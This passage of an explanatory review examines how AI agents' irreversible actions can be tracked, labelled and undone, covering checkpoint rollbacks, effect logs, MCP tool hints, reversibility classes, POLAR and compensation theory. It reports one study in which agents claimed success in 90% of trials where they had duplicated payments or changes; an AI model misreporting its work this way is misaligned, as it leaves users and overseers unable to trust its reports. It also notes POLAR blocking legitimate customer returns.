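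A careful agent could also check the bank's records before paying, but a restored agent sees an ordinary unpaid invoice, with no error message to prompt a check. In Li's trials, when a request had gone through but the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models received an error message and usually checked before trying again, so they produced duplicates only 0.5% of the time. The closest case in the trials to a restored agent's situation is a request that the network delivered twice without any error, and there the same models ended up with duplicates 74% of the time. A firm also can't rely on the agent to report the problem, because agents reported success in 90% of the trials in which they had duplicated something.

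The software could compute the key from the request itself, so that the same amount to the same person always has the same key. Trofimov and Novikov checked this against their recorded runs. It would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly the software compared requests. But in 30 runs it would also have matched changes the task required, such as putting a product back in the cart after an order had failed. Similarly, if Bob is owed $500 twice, the two requests would have the same key.

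### When the agent's record is wrong

A mismatch between the agent's record and the world can do harm beyond duplicates. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents just after they had changed a database in AppWorld. They then varied whether the agent's record said the change had succeeded and whether the change was actually in the database. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, continued from there and completed the whole task this often:

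| | Change is in the database | Change is not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Record says it succeeded | 49% | 28% |
| Record says it failed | 38% | 45% |

The models did worse whenever the record was wrong. The 28% corresponds to restoring files or a database but keeping the conversation, which Cline and Claude Code both allow for files. The 38% is closer to Bob's case, where the effect remains but the agent has no record of it, though having no record may mislead an agent less than being told that nothing has changed. When the change had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs if the record wrongly showed the change as failed, compared with 4% if the record was right.

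In another experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues edited the history of an agent that had saved a wrong value, then had a model take over. With a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the right value, the model got 66% of the next few values right, compared with 51% with a neutral note. Rewriting the history as if the agent had saved the right value all along lowered the share from 50% to 44%. Part of the note's benefit came from giving the model the answer. Still, a tool that restores an agent should probably tell it what it has already done, and ADK's log of undone requests is one place the tool could find this.

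### Keeping a log outside the agent

An effect log records the actions an agent has taken in the outside world. It has to be kept outside the recovery boundary, or the rollback will erase it along with the agent's memory.

Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After the agent is restored, a second language model compares each new call with the log. The model ignores details that normally change, such as reference numbers and times, and looks at those that show what the agent intends, such as the amount and the recipient. If the new call means the same as an old one, ACRFence returns the old reply without paying again. If the recipient is different, it blocks the call, displays the earlier entry and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch of work.

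Zheng and colleagues tested the failure but did not build this remedy. They acknowledge that the second model could misclassify calls. It might, for instance, mistake a second genuine $500 invoice for a repeat of the first.

Recording an action before it happens, rather than after, does not make recovery reliable. Wu and colleagues set up 96 workflows that sent payments or messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the checkpoint that recorded it. When the agent acted first, recovery failed in 90 of the 96, typically because the agent had no record of the action and repeated it. When the software recorded the action first, recovery failed in 93, typically because the agent skipped something it had never done. High failure rates were to be expected because every interruption came at the worst moment.

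The software can instead log each action twice, once before the call and once after the reply. If only the first entry exists after a crash, the call's outcome is uncertain. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) proposes stopping at that point and asking a human operator. If the operator retries, the number of duplicates cannot exceed the number of calls in progress at the time of the crash.

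The software can also query the outside service to find out what happened. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) describes a system that gives each action a fixed identifier, logs the action before sending it, and checks with the service after a crash. In 200 tests with crashes and repeated requests, it produced no duplicates, while three simpler systems produced 117 each.

Xu then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the log, the service's own check still prevented duplicates, but the system had no final record of any of the 170 actions that had taken effect. When the system kept the log but did not ask the service, all 100 crashes that came just after an action left that action's outcome unknown. The full system was more reliable but handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one.

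Xu replayed the same recorded model responses in every configuration, so the tests did not include an agent that writes its request differently after being restored. The tests support using a log to recover from crashes, but they don't show that the log would recognise Bob's second payment.

Asking the service can also fail, because it will have no trace of a first request that is still on its way. Li proved that, without a known limit on such delays, no amount of checking can guarantee that the action happens exactly once. Sending the same key with both requests solves this, because the service will then act on only one of them. Li therefore suggests that the software keep one key for each intended action and substitute it for any new key the agent makes up.

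For Bob's payment, the software could base the key on the invoice number, which existed before the checkpoint and stays the same after the rollback. Two attempts to pay the same invoice would then share a key, and separate invoices would have different keys even if both were for $500. This would work only if every payment went through the software. In one version of Trofimov and Novikov's pilot, 503 of the agent's 823 requests to change something bypassed the program that was supposed to track them. Blocking direct requests stopped the bypassing but did not reduce the harm, because the agent was still choosing its own identifiers.

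## How well do labels and models predict whether an action can be undone?

A program such as ACRFence can log every irreversible call only if somebody has decided beforehand which calls those are. Developers often do this with a reversibility label, a mark on a tool or action that states in advance whether it can be undone. Other systems compute a score before each call or ask a language model. These methods use different information:

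| Method | Who or what decides | Information used |
|---|---|---|
| Tool annotation | The tool's developer, in advance | What the tool generally does |
| Declared class | The people who keep a registry of tools, in advance | The tool, plus the details of the call where a rule covers them |
| Computed score | A program that applies hand-written rules before each call | The call and the current contents of the database |
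| Model's judgment | A language model | The call, and often the conversation that led to it |

When the calendar agent moved a client meeting to Friday, the developer knew what the calendar tool does, a program could have found the inverse action, and a model could have read the worker's request. But nothing in the table covers the client's software, which was about to buy a train ticket. It is unclear whether any label could be enough, but existing labels also go wrong for more ordinary reasons.

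### Labels from a tool's developer

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It lets developers attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool, which a March blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains:

- Read-only: the tool doesn't change anything.
- Destructive: the tool may delete or overwrite things, as opposed to only adding them.
- Idempotent: an agent can safely repeat the same call.
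- Open-world: the tool deals with outside people or systems.

If a developer leaves a tool's hints blank, other software should assume that the tool may destroy something, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. Software should also distrust hints from an unknown source, since a tool labelled "read-only" could still delete files.

An agent can't tell from any of the four hints whether it can undo an action. An email tool adds a message and deletes nothing, so a developer could reasonably label it non-destructive, even though nobody can make the recipient forget the message. Overwriting a file is destructive even when a backup makes it easy to reverse. Trofimov and Novikov point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) that developers also can't use the hints to indicate that a compensating action exists, or that outsiders may see a result before somebody withdraws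 it.

Many developers don't fill in the hints at all. Trofimov and Novikov collected the hints of 98,291 tools from the official MCP registry and found at least one hint on 74% of them. The share falls to 53% without a single publisher that supplied 45% of the tools and set all four hints on every one. The "destructive" hint is meaningless on a read-only tool, and only 12.9% of all tools had a meaningful one. Just 3.1% were labeled destructive.

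A smaller study, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026), found even fewer labels. Afsar drew 400 locally installed MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents) at random and managed to start 195. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no labels. The figure was 41.5% in an earlier, hand-picked set, so studies of well-known tools probably overstate how common labelling is. Developers labelled either all of a server's tools or none.

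Even where the hints exist, few applications use them. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced how 41 popular open-source applications and developer toolkits handle an ordinary call to an MCP tool. By default, a "destructive" hint makes no difference in 39 of them, because 32 have no approval step and seven ask the user whether or not the tool has the hint. One of those seven, the code editor VS Code, skips the question for tools marked read-only. The other two applications are coding agents. Codex CLI takes the "destructive" hint into account when deciding whether to ask, and Qwen Code leaves the decision to a language model.

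Yao and colleagues also estimated what would happen if every application asked for approval unless a tool was labelled read-only or non-destructive. They paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 of the applications. By default, 60.7% of the pairs had no approval step, and the policy would cut this to 5.4%. In the remaining pairs, the tool was apparently mislabelled as read-only or non-destructive. The policy would also add many needless approval requests. Among tools that looked risky but were not destructive, the share of pairs in which the user had to approve a call would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

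The hints also stay the same for every call. An email tool has the same hints whether the agent sends a reminder to its own user or a recall notice to 600 customers. A Model Context Protocol interest group lists as an open question whether annotations should be able to change between calls.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi propose more detailed labels, with five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy for the agent |
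|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved beforehand |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
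| R4, irreversible | The action discloses something, destroys it for good or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act without authorisation |

An action is R1 only if it meets all three conditions for exact restoration: a full record, the authority to restore it and no outside observers. A calendar edit that nobody else sees could be R1. Changes to passwords or access rights are R3, even if changing them back takes only a moment.

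A registry applies these classes to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. Each tool's class reflects the most serious thing it can do, and rules can lower the class for narrower uses. A tool that runs any database query might be R4 in general but R0 for a simple lookup. Such rules are easy to get wrong because a query that begins with SELECT looks like a lookup but can call a function that changes data. The classifier therefore recognises only specific safe forms and treats any unknown tool as R4.

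A class can also depend on how an operator has set up its tools. An operator may lower a file edit to R1 by having a copy saved first. If saving the copy fails, the original class applies. Operators cannot lower the class of a disclosure this way, because a backup doesn't affect what people have read. The classifier can also take earlier calls into account. Once an agent has read data, a stricter mode treats any call that could send data outside as R4, unless the operator has approved the destination.

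The registry puts 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Waghmare and Sufi call these labels drafts, and how to treat notifications is still unsettled. Under their current convention, a message that the agent deliberately sends to an outsider is R4, but if a change triggers a notification as a side effect, only the change counts. Moving the client meeting could therefore be labeled R1, even though the notice led the client's software to buy a ticket.

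Zhai and colleagues also assign each action a class and use these classes to compute a ratio for the whole task. They regard this ratio as fixed by the available tools and known before the agent starts. This works only if a tool's class is correct in every situation where an agent might use the tool.

### Where labels disagree

Waghmare and Sufi compared their classes with the MCP hints by translating each hint into a class. Read-only became R0, and open-world changes became R4. For changes within a closed system, "non-destructive" became R1 and "destructive" became R3. Among the 481 tools whose hints they could verify, the two classes differed for 118 (24.5%). The hint's class was higher for 85 of these tools and lower for 33.

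If an agent had to ask the user before using any tool at R2 or above, 61 of these differences would change whether it asks. An agent following the hints would skip approval for 20 tools that need it under the registry, and would ask for approval for 41 tools that don't.

In a separate review, Sufi rated 150 of the tools with help from an AI system. He held back on two for lack of evidence. Of the other 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. Both comparisons look very different when broken down by class:

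| Class in the registry | Hints gave the same class | Reviewer gave the same class |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 280 of 303 (92%) | 28 of 34 (82%) |
| R1 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 1 of 31 (3%) |
| R2 | 0 of 13 | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| R3 | 3 of 39 (8%) | 11 of 33 (33%) |
| R4 | 73 of 98 (74%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |

The labels mostly agree about tools that change nothing and tools whose effects are clearly permanent, but they disagree about the tools in between, where an agent might rely on an undo. Excluding the tools that the registry classes as harmless, the hints match the registry for only 83 of 178 tools (47%). Part of the mismatch comes from the translation, which cannot produce R2 and turns every open-world change into R4.

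The registry lists 31 tools as R1, meaning that an agent can exactly restore the state that existed before the tool was used. The reviewer agreed about only one of them. He rated 15 as compensable, 10 as hard to recover and five as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences in the review partly to assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it, so two people can agree about what a tool does and still put it in different classes.

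The review is weak evidence about which label is right. Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, gave nine ratings interactively, with explanations, and approved the other 139 in batches from AI proposals. AI had also helped draft the registry. At least one proposal wrongly put a browser's search tool in R0, even though the tool has an option that writes the results to a file.

The overall match of 51% also depends on which tools were sampled. The review included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, where agreement is much easier. Weighting each class by its size in the registry would raise the match to about 74%. Neither figure measures how often the registry is correct.

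### One tool, several outcomes

Recovery tests can show that a label is wrong. The registry labels saving a new version in Git as R1 because a standard command reverses it. In an ordinary project, that command restored everything Waghmare and Sufi measured. During an unfinished merge of two versions, it restored the files but not Git's markers of the merge. The R1 label is therefore correct only when no merge is in progress, a condition missing from the label.

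Closing a browser tab depends even more on the circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi put drafts into several test forms, closed the tab and then used the browser's own function for reopening it:

| How the form handled the draft | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Whole draft | Whole draft | Nothing |
| Saved only for the current browser session | Whole draft | Whole draft | Nothing |
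| Saved on the computer after every change | Whole draft | Whole draft | Whole draft |
| Saved on the computer after the first edit only | Whole draft | Whole draft | First edit only |
| Editor with formatting, nothing saved | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Whether a draft can be recovered also depends on how the page is reopened. When the researchers opened its address in a new tab instead, the unsaved drafts were gone in all three browsers. Only the form that saved every change restored the whole draft, and even that form failed in Chromium and Firefox when the browser restarted with a fresh user profile.

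The registry lists closing a tab as R3, and the reviewer rated closing the browser R4. Some of these drafts came back with one command, which would fit R1, while others did not come back by either route. An agent that knows only the tool's name cannot tell these cases apart. It would also need to know which browser it is using and how the page saves text, which the user might not know either.

The researchers operated Safari through its normal desktop interface but ran Chromium and Firefox without a visible window, and the three browsers also had different settings, so the test does not prove that Safari is worse at keeping drafts. Even when the form was empty, the text might have been recoverable another way.

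### What an accuracy test would require

To measure how often a label is right, researchers would need a representative sample of real calls. For each call, they would have to carry out the action, try to undo it, look for effects on other people and systems, and compare the result with the label.

The comparison of 481 tools checks one label against another, and either or both could be wrong. The assisted review compares an opinion with a draft. The browser and Git tests do observe what was restored, but Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to probe particular claims, so the results can't be used to estimate a rate. Their classifier also gave the expected class in all 738 checks of its rules. They had derived the expected answers from those same rules, so the checks show that the software follows the rules but don't test whether the rules are correct.

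### POLAR: looking for a way back

Instead of relying on a fixed label, a program can search for a way to reverse each action before the agent takes it. This is the approach of Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*. A person first writes rules about how each tool's effects can be reversed. Before each call that would change something, the program reads the current state of the database, works backwards through the proposed actions and looks for a way to reverse each one. The matching rule gives that step a score φ between 0 and 1:

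| What the rule states | Score |
|---|---|
| Another action exactly reverses this one | *w* |
| The action is reversible while a certain condition holds | *w* if it holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another action compensates for this one at some cost | *w*(1 − *c*) |
| The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system, such as sending an email | 0 |

Here *w* is the rule author's confidence in the rule, and *c* is a weight for the loss, such as a cancellation fee. A whole plan π gets the score of its weakest step *u*:

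φ(π) = min φ(*u*)

For example, suppose one step of a plan has an exact inverse with *w* = 0.99, and another is compensable with *w* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.05. The second step scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the plan gets the same score. This is above POLAR's threshold of 0.80, so the agent may go ahead. If the plan also included an email to a customer, the plan's score would be 0 and the program would block the plan.

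People chose the weights behind the score, and POLAR never carried out any of the reversals it found, so a score of 0.855 doesn't mean an attempt to undo the plan has an 85.5% chance of success. The threshold can also make a large difference. In a set of logged decisions for an airline, 36.6% had at least one option that passed at 0.80, but only 17.6% did at 0.85.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Six models acted as the agent, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model, company and method. One alternative was a critic, a second language model that reviewed each proposed change and could block it. The researchers measured the average score for completing the tasks:

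| Simulated company | POLAR scored higher than no check | POLAR scored higher than the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 models | 6 of 6 models |
| Shop | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Telecom company | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

On the airline tasks, POLAR raised the scores of the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 but lowered those of the two strongest by 0.07 and 0.12. The largest drop was on the shop tasks, where one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges in those tasks. These actions are hard to reverse, but a customer may legitimately want them.

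Another experiment gives reason to doubt that the search for inverse actions explains the gains at the airline. Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses, and since the airline's rules contained none, the program blocked nearly every change. This crude version raised the score of one of the weaker models by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent may simply do better when it can change less, because it makes fewer wrong changes.

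The task scores don't show whether POLAR judged reversibility correctly, because nobody labelled the 1,745 calls it blocked in these tests as harmful or harmless. According to the rules, about half of those calls had an effect outside the system. For nearly all the others, POLAR found no way to undo them completely. POLAR may also approve an action that can't be fully undone if whoever wrote the rules remembered that another action reverses the database change but forgot that the original action also sends an email.

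### Asking a model

The simplest method is to ask a language model whether an action can be undone. The POLAR paper includes an older prompt that gives the model the tool's name and the details of the call, and tells it to answer with one word, "REVERSIBLE" or "IRREVERSIBLE". The critic in the main results instead used a two-step procedure that also drew on the conversation, so those results don't measure how well a model answers the direct question. The critic also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

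Newer models do well on the related question of whether a tool is destructive when they can read its code. Yao and colleagues had two models judge each tool in their sample, with a third model settling disagreements. Two people then checked 60 tools without knowing the models' answers. They were sure about 56, and the models agreed with them on 51 of those. In the other five, the models had called something destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

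This is encouraging because errors of that kind lead to extra questions rather than lost data. But five cases are too few to show that models nearly always err on the side of caution. The people also judged the tools from their code without running them, so they could have missed the same effects as the models. The question was about the worst a tool could do, which is easier to answer than whether a particular call will have a lasting effect.

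An agent may also infer from a tool's name that a mistake can be undone. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents whose tools returned incomplete results, which could hide a reason not to act. When the researchers gave 13 agents a reversible action instead of an irreversible one, the agents acted more often and disclosed little to the user. That is sensible if the action is reversible, but if the name is misleading, the agent will be less careful when it most needs to check.

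### How common are irreversible actions?

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from its public API, which customers use to connect their own software to Anthropic's models. About 8,000 of the actions (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude classified each call from its context, including the customer's instructions to the model and the conversation up to that point. But Anthropic could not link separate requests into complete sessions, and it could see little of the systems its customers had built. It could not tell whether an apparent financial trade had taken place or whether a person reviewed an action later. The classification also did not distinguish real work from tests.

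For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying data, but they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. Claude marked only 0.8% of calls as irreversible, so even rare errors could change that share substantially. If Claude had wrongly marked 0.4% of the reversible calls as irreversible, those errors would make up about half of the 0.8%. If it had made no such errors but had missed half of the irreversible calls, the true share would be 1.6%.

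The 0.8% is also a share of all calls, including read-only calls, so the share among calls that change something must be higher. Tasks with many calls count for more in such a sample, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same files repeatedly.

A small share of calls can still affect many tasks. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible action in a task of *n* calls would be

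1 − 0.992ⁿ

This comes to 33% for 50 calls and 55% for 100. In practice, irreversible actions are probably concentrated in fewer tasks, because an agent that answers customers sends many emails and one that edits code may send none. Anthropic would have needed the complete sessions to find the actual share of tasks that include an irreversible action.

Later studies give quite different figures, mainly because they count tools instead of calls:

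| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Calls that appeared irreversible to Claude | 0.8% |
| Trofimov and Novikov, September 2026 | Tools that their developers had labelled destructive | 3.1% |
| Yao and colleagues, November 2026 | Tools that models judged destructive, in 40 randomly chosen projects | 21% |
| Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026 | Tools in their registry with the draft label R4 | 21.5% |

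An agent can have many tools that could do permanent damage and rarely use them, so 0.8% of calls is compatible with 21% of tools. The gap between 3.1% and 21% is more worrying because it suggests that many tools with lasting effects don't have a label that would warn an agent. However, the two studies looked at different tools, and Yao and colleagues also counted sending messages, moving money and running arbitrary commands as destructive.

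Anthropic's figure may also be out of date, since its data ends in early 2026. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) sorts 177,436 MCP tools by whether they let an agent read data, analyse it or act on the world. Action tools' share of usage rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026, according to a summary in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026). Agents mostly read data at first and now have far more opportunities to change something, though many of their actions may be easy to reverse.

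## Can reversibility be judged at the moment of action?

Labels for the same tool often conflict on whether an agent can undo what the tool does, and more careful labelling would resolve some of these conflicts. But a person or program labelling an action beforehand can use only what they know at that point. A decision about reversibility based only on this information is a local judgment. Could a good enough local judgment always be right?

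### The case for a fixed class

Zhai and colleagues in effect answer yes. They put every action in one of four classes:

- Idempotent (I): the action doesn't change the world, such as reading a file.
- Reversible (R): the action has an exact inverse, such as setting a flag and unsetting it.
- Compensable (K): the action has no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
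- Irreversible (X): no compensation exists, or it costs too much, as when somebody deletes unique data without a backup.

The class comes with the tool, so an agent can look it up before acting. For a task *T*, Zhai and colleagues then compute a reversibility ratio:

ρ(*T*) = (number of tools in class I or R) / (number of tools)

With eight tools, six of them in class I or R, the ratio ρ is 0.75. The paper infers that a run of *n* steps will include, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions that cost something to reverse or can't be reversed, or five in a run of 20 steps. This follows only if K and X tools account for at least as large a share of the agent's actions as of its tools. An agent that edits files 19 times and sends one email has taken one such action, whatever the ratio.

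The classes are useful once an agent has them. If the user changes the request halfway through a task, the agent can look for the earliest K or X action that conflicts with the new request and go back to just before it. Zhai and colleagues tested this in 1,008 runs of simulated tasks, such as planning an event or arranging travel. The results were about as good as those from starting over, and the agent discarded less than a tenth as many finished steps. But the researchers had marked each simulated tool with its class, so the runs didn't test whether anyone can assign the classes correctly.

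### One call, two worlds

Setting a flag looks like a safe example of a reversible action. Suppose an agent maintains a manufacturer's list of suppliers. At 9:00 it misreads a message and deactivates a supplier, which sets a flag on the supplier's record. At 9:30 an employee notices and unsets the flag. The company also has an ordering job, a program that buys parts from whichever supplier is active. Here are two ways the morning could go:

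| Time | Early world | Late world |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent deactivates the supplier | The agent deactivates the supplier |
| 9:15 | The ordering job finds the supplier inactive and buys the parts from a rival for $4,000, with no right to cancel | |
| 9:30 | The employee reactivates the supplier | The employee reactivates the supplier |
| 10:00 | | The ordering job buys the parts from the usual supplier for $3,000 |

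In the late world the undo leaves nothing behind that matters to the company. In the early world the company has lost $1,000.

Suppose everything the agent has at 9:00 is the same in both worlds: the message, the supplier's record, the tool's description and the agent's instructions. A rule for judging reversibility that always gives the same answer for the same information will then give the same answer in both worlds. That answer is wrong in the early world if it is "reversible" and wrong in the late world if it is "irreversible".

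Guessing does not solve this problem. A rule that answers "reversible" with probability *p* is right with probability *p* in the late world and 1 − *p* in the early world. These probabilities add up to 1, so the rule cannot be right more than half the time in both worlds. A more capable model has the same problem because its input is the same *x*.

Giving the agent the ordering job's timetable would let it tell these two worlds apart and judge both correctly. But a buyer at the company might open the supplier list at 9:10, see that the usual supplier is gone and telephone the rival. At 9:00 the buyer may not have decided to look at the list, so the agent cannot yet find this out. Each addition to *x* removes some pairs of worlds that look alike, but others remain as long as somebody outside the agent's control can read the record.

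The timing of the undo matters too. If the employee had reactivated the supplier at 9:10, the deactivation would have been harmless in either scenario. So whether an action is reversible depends on its circumstances and how soon it is undone, not only on the tool.

Local judgments can still be right most of the time. If the ordering job runs early on one morning in 20, an agent that always answers "reversible" will be right 95% of the time. It could also give a more careful answer, such as "reversible until somebody reads the list". That answer is correct whether or not the job runs early, but the employee still wouldn't know whether anybody will read the list before 9:30.

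### Two backups

An agent's local judgment that an action is reversible can also be correct when made but wrong by the time the agent acts. Suppose a company has only two copies of a finished project's files, one on an office server and one in a cloud account. One agent is assigned to free space on the server, and another to cut the cloud bill. At 9:00 each agent confirms that the other copy exists and correctly concludes that the files could be restored from it. At 9:01 both agents delete their copies, and the files are gone.

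Deleting either the office copy or the cloud copy can be undone by copying the files back from the other location. But in each case, restoring the files requires the copy that the other agent is about to delete.

In the supplier case, the buyer may not have decided by 9:00 whether to look at the list. Here all the facts were available at 9:00, and a single agent asked about both deletions together could have seen the problem. Taking turns would also have helped. If one agent had deleted the office copy first and the second agent had then checked again, the second agent would have found that it was about to delete the last copy.

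Taking turns does not ensure that the earlier judgment stays correct, however. Suppose an agent deletes the office copy on Monday, and on Thursday an employee closes the cloud account, which held the other copy, without checking. Monday's deletion becomes irreversible after three days, although nobody has done anything further to the office server. Zhai and colleagues' example of an irreversible action, deleting unique data without a backup, raises the same problem, because whether data is unique depends on what has happened to the other copies. A class attached to the delete tool cannot reflect that.

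### Undoing the consequences first

A single program can be reversed by undoing its last action, then the one before it, and so on. When many programs run at the same time, there may be no single last action. Vincent Danos and Jean Krivine addressed this in 2004 by introducing causal-consistent reversibility, which allows any action to be undone once every action that depends on it has been undone. *A Modular Formalization of Reversibility for Concurrent Models and Languages* (Bernadet and Lanese, 2016) describes this as the reference notion in the field.

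*A Theory of Reversibility for Erlang* (Lanese, Nishida and colleagues, 2018) applies the rule to Erlang, a programming language in which programs communicate by sending messages. If one program starts a second, undoing the start requires first undoing everything the second program did.

Bernadet and Lanese's version of the rule is easy to apply by hand. In the early world, let *d* be the deactivation at 9:00 and *o* the order at 9:15. Suppose that at 9:10 a clerk also changed another supplier's phone number, and call this *p*. The history is then

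*d* *p* *o*

Two neighbouring actions can swap places if they are independent, meaning that either order gives the same result. The phone number is independent of the other two actions, but the order depends on the deactivation. An action can be undone if swaps can bring it to the end of the history:

1. *d* can swap with *p*, which gives *p* *d* *o*. It cannot swap with *o*, so nobody can undo it yet.
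2. Undoing *o* leaves *p* *d*.
3. Now *d* is at the end, and undoing it leaves *p*.

The clerk's phone number remains, even though the clerk entered it after the agent's mistake. Restoring the whole list to its state at 8:59 would have erased it. The employee's undo at 9:30 avoided that loss but broke the rule in another way, because it reversed *d* while *o* was still in effect.

The mathematics assumes that every action can be undone once its consequences have been undone. This works inside a program because the program can store its whole history. But the rival supplier doesn't have to cancel the order. If it refuses, nobody can undo the deactivation in this strict sense, although the employee should still reactivate the original supplier.

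### How shared records make the check possible

To follow the rule, somebody has to find out what depends on an action. Each party may know only some of the consequences, but it can check its own part if the parties share records of the messages between them.

*Fine-grained Causal Reversibility for Asynchronous Channel-based Programming* (Oguchi, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) sets out when an action can be undone in a simplified version of the programming language Go, where programs communicate through queues. Each program keeps a history of the messages it has sent and received, and each queue keeps its unread messages and a history of those already read. Every message has a unique key that identifies it in both the program's and the queue's records, and an undo has to match in both. A program can take back a message only while it is unread. If another program has read it, that program must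 first undo the reading, which puts the message back in the queue.

Imagine that the supplier list worked like this, and that the deactivation went out as message 41. In the early world, the records at 9:30 would be:

| Party | Its record |
|---|---|
| Agent | Sent message 41 |
| Queue | Message 41 has been read |
| Ordering job | Read message 41, then placed order 7 |

The queue blocks the employee from taking back message 41 because the ordering job has already read it. The job would have to undo that reading, and its record shows that it must cancel order 7 first. If the rival refuses to cancel it, the undo stops there and the employee learns why. If the job had not yet read message 41, the employee could take it back at once.

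With the records, somebody can therefore tell the two worlds apart at 9:30, although no rule could distinguish them at 9:00. Somebody attempting an undo can use the records to check it, but not to predict whether that check will succeed.

Another program could block such an undo by adding an unrelated message to the queue after message 41, which would then no longer be the newest. Oguchi and colleagues allow independent messages to swap places, much as *d* and *p* did, so the newer message need not block the undo. They developed the method for debugging. In their example, two programs send a stream of zeros and a stream of ones through the same queue, and the receiver fails when it tries to divide by zero. A programmer can go back to the zero that caused the failure without undoing every unrelated message.

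*Enabling Replications and Contexts in Reversible Concurrent Calculus* (Aubert and Medic, 2021) reports that two earlier models could require a search through the memory of every thread, or separate line of work, before a single backward step. Its own model gives each thread its own supply of identifiers. One thread might number its steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and another 1, 3, 5. When the two threads interact, the joint step carries a number from each, such as 0 and 1. Two possible next steps are independent if they have no number in common, which can be checked without searching the other threads.

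This shows that a local check can be enough, provided every participant uses the numbering scheme. The buyer who reads the supplier list on a screen and then makes a phone call isn't using it. Neither the list nor the agent has an identifier for that call, so checking identifiers would miss the one consequence that mattered.

### When is a compensation sound?

Causal-consistent reversibility requires undoing an action's consequences before the action itself, but often those consequences have to stay. The company may be unable to cancel an order, or a customer who did nothing wrong may deserve to keep a purchase. For such cases, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, developed a theory for determining whether one can remove an action while leaving in place the transactions that depend on it.

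As Colombo and Pace explain, the test takes the point of view of those dependent transactions, which are the ones that use values the original action could have written. A compensation is sound if they end up exactly as they would have done had the original action never run. Let *T* be the agent's action, *D* the dependent transactions and *C* the compensation. Starting from the same state *S*, the test requires

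result of (*T*, then *D*, then *C*) = result of (*D* alone)

The right-hand side is a counterfactual, so nobody can observe it directly. In a small example, though, one can work it out.

At 9:00 an agent mistakenly books a seat on a flight. At 9:05 a customer, Nadia, tries to book one too. At 9:20 somebody cancels the agent's booking. Whether the cancellation is sound depends on how many seats were left:

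| | Two seats left at 9:00 | One seat left at 9:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00: the agent books a seat | One left | None left |
| 9:05: Nadia tries to book | She gets a seat; none left | The airline refuses her; none left |
| 9:20: somebody cancels the agent's booking | One left | One left |
| What would have happened without the agent | Nadia has a seat; one left | Nadia has a seat; none left |
| Is the cancellation sound? | Yes | No |

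A check that compared the number of free seats with the number at 9:00 would get both cases wrong. If two seats were free at 9:00, it would find one and report a failure, although Nadia properly bought the other. If only one was free at 9:00, it would find one again and report success, although Nadia has no seat.

The two cases differ in whether the order of events matters. With two seats, Nadia gets one whether the cancellation comes before or after her attempt, but with one seat, she gets it only if the cancellation comes first. A compensation is certain to be sound if each of its steps gives the same result whether it runs before or after each step of the dependent transactions. Additions and subtractions usually meet this condition, but not when a program bases a decision on the total, such as refusing a customer when no seats are left.

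By 9:20 Nadia has left the airline's website and bought a train ticket. The airline can email her about the free seat, but she may no longer want it. If she had joined a waiting list, she could have received the seat automatically after the cancellation. A waiting list would not help someone who saw "sold out" and never tried to book.

The airline could also adopt a weaker test, which requires only that certain conditions still hold after the compensation. A natural condition is that the airline has not sold more seats than the aircraft has. The cancellation passes that test even with one seat left. Whether the cancellation counts as a success then depends on whose interests the conditions cover, and an airline's database is more likely to protect the airline from overbooking than to protect Nadia from a mistaken refusal.

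### What a developer can prove in advance

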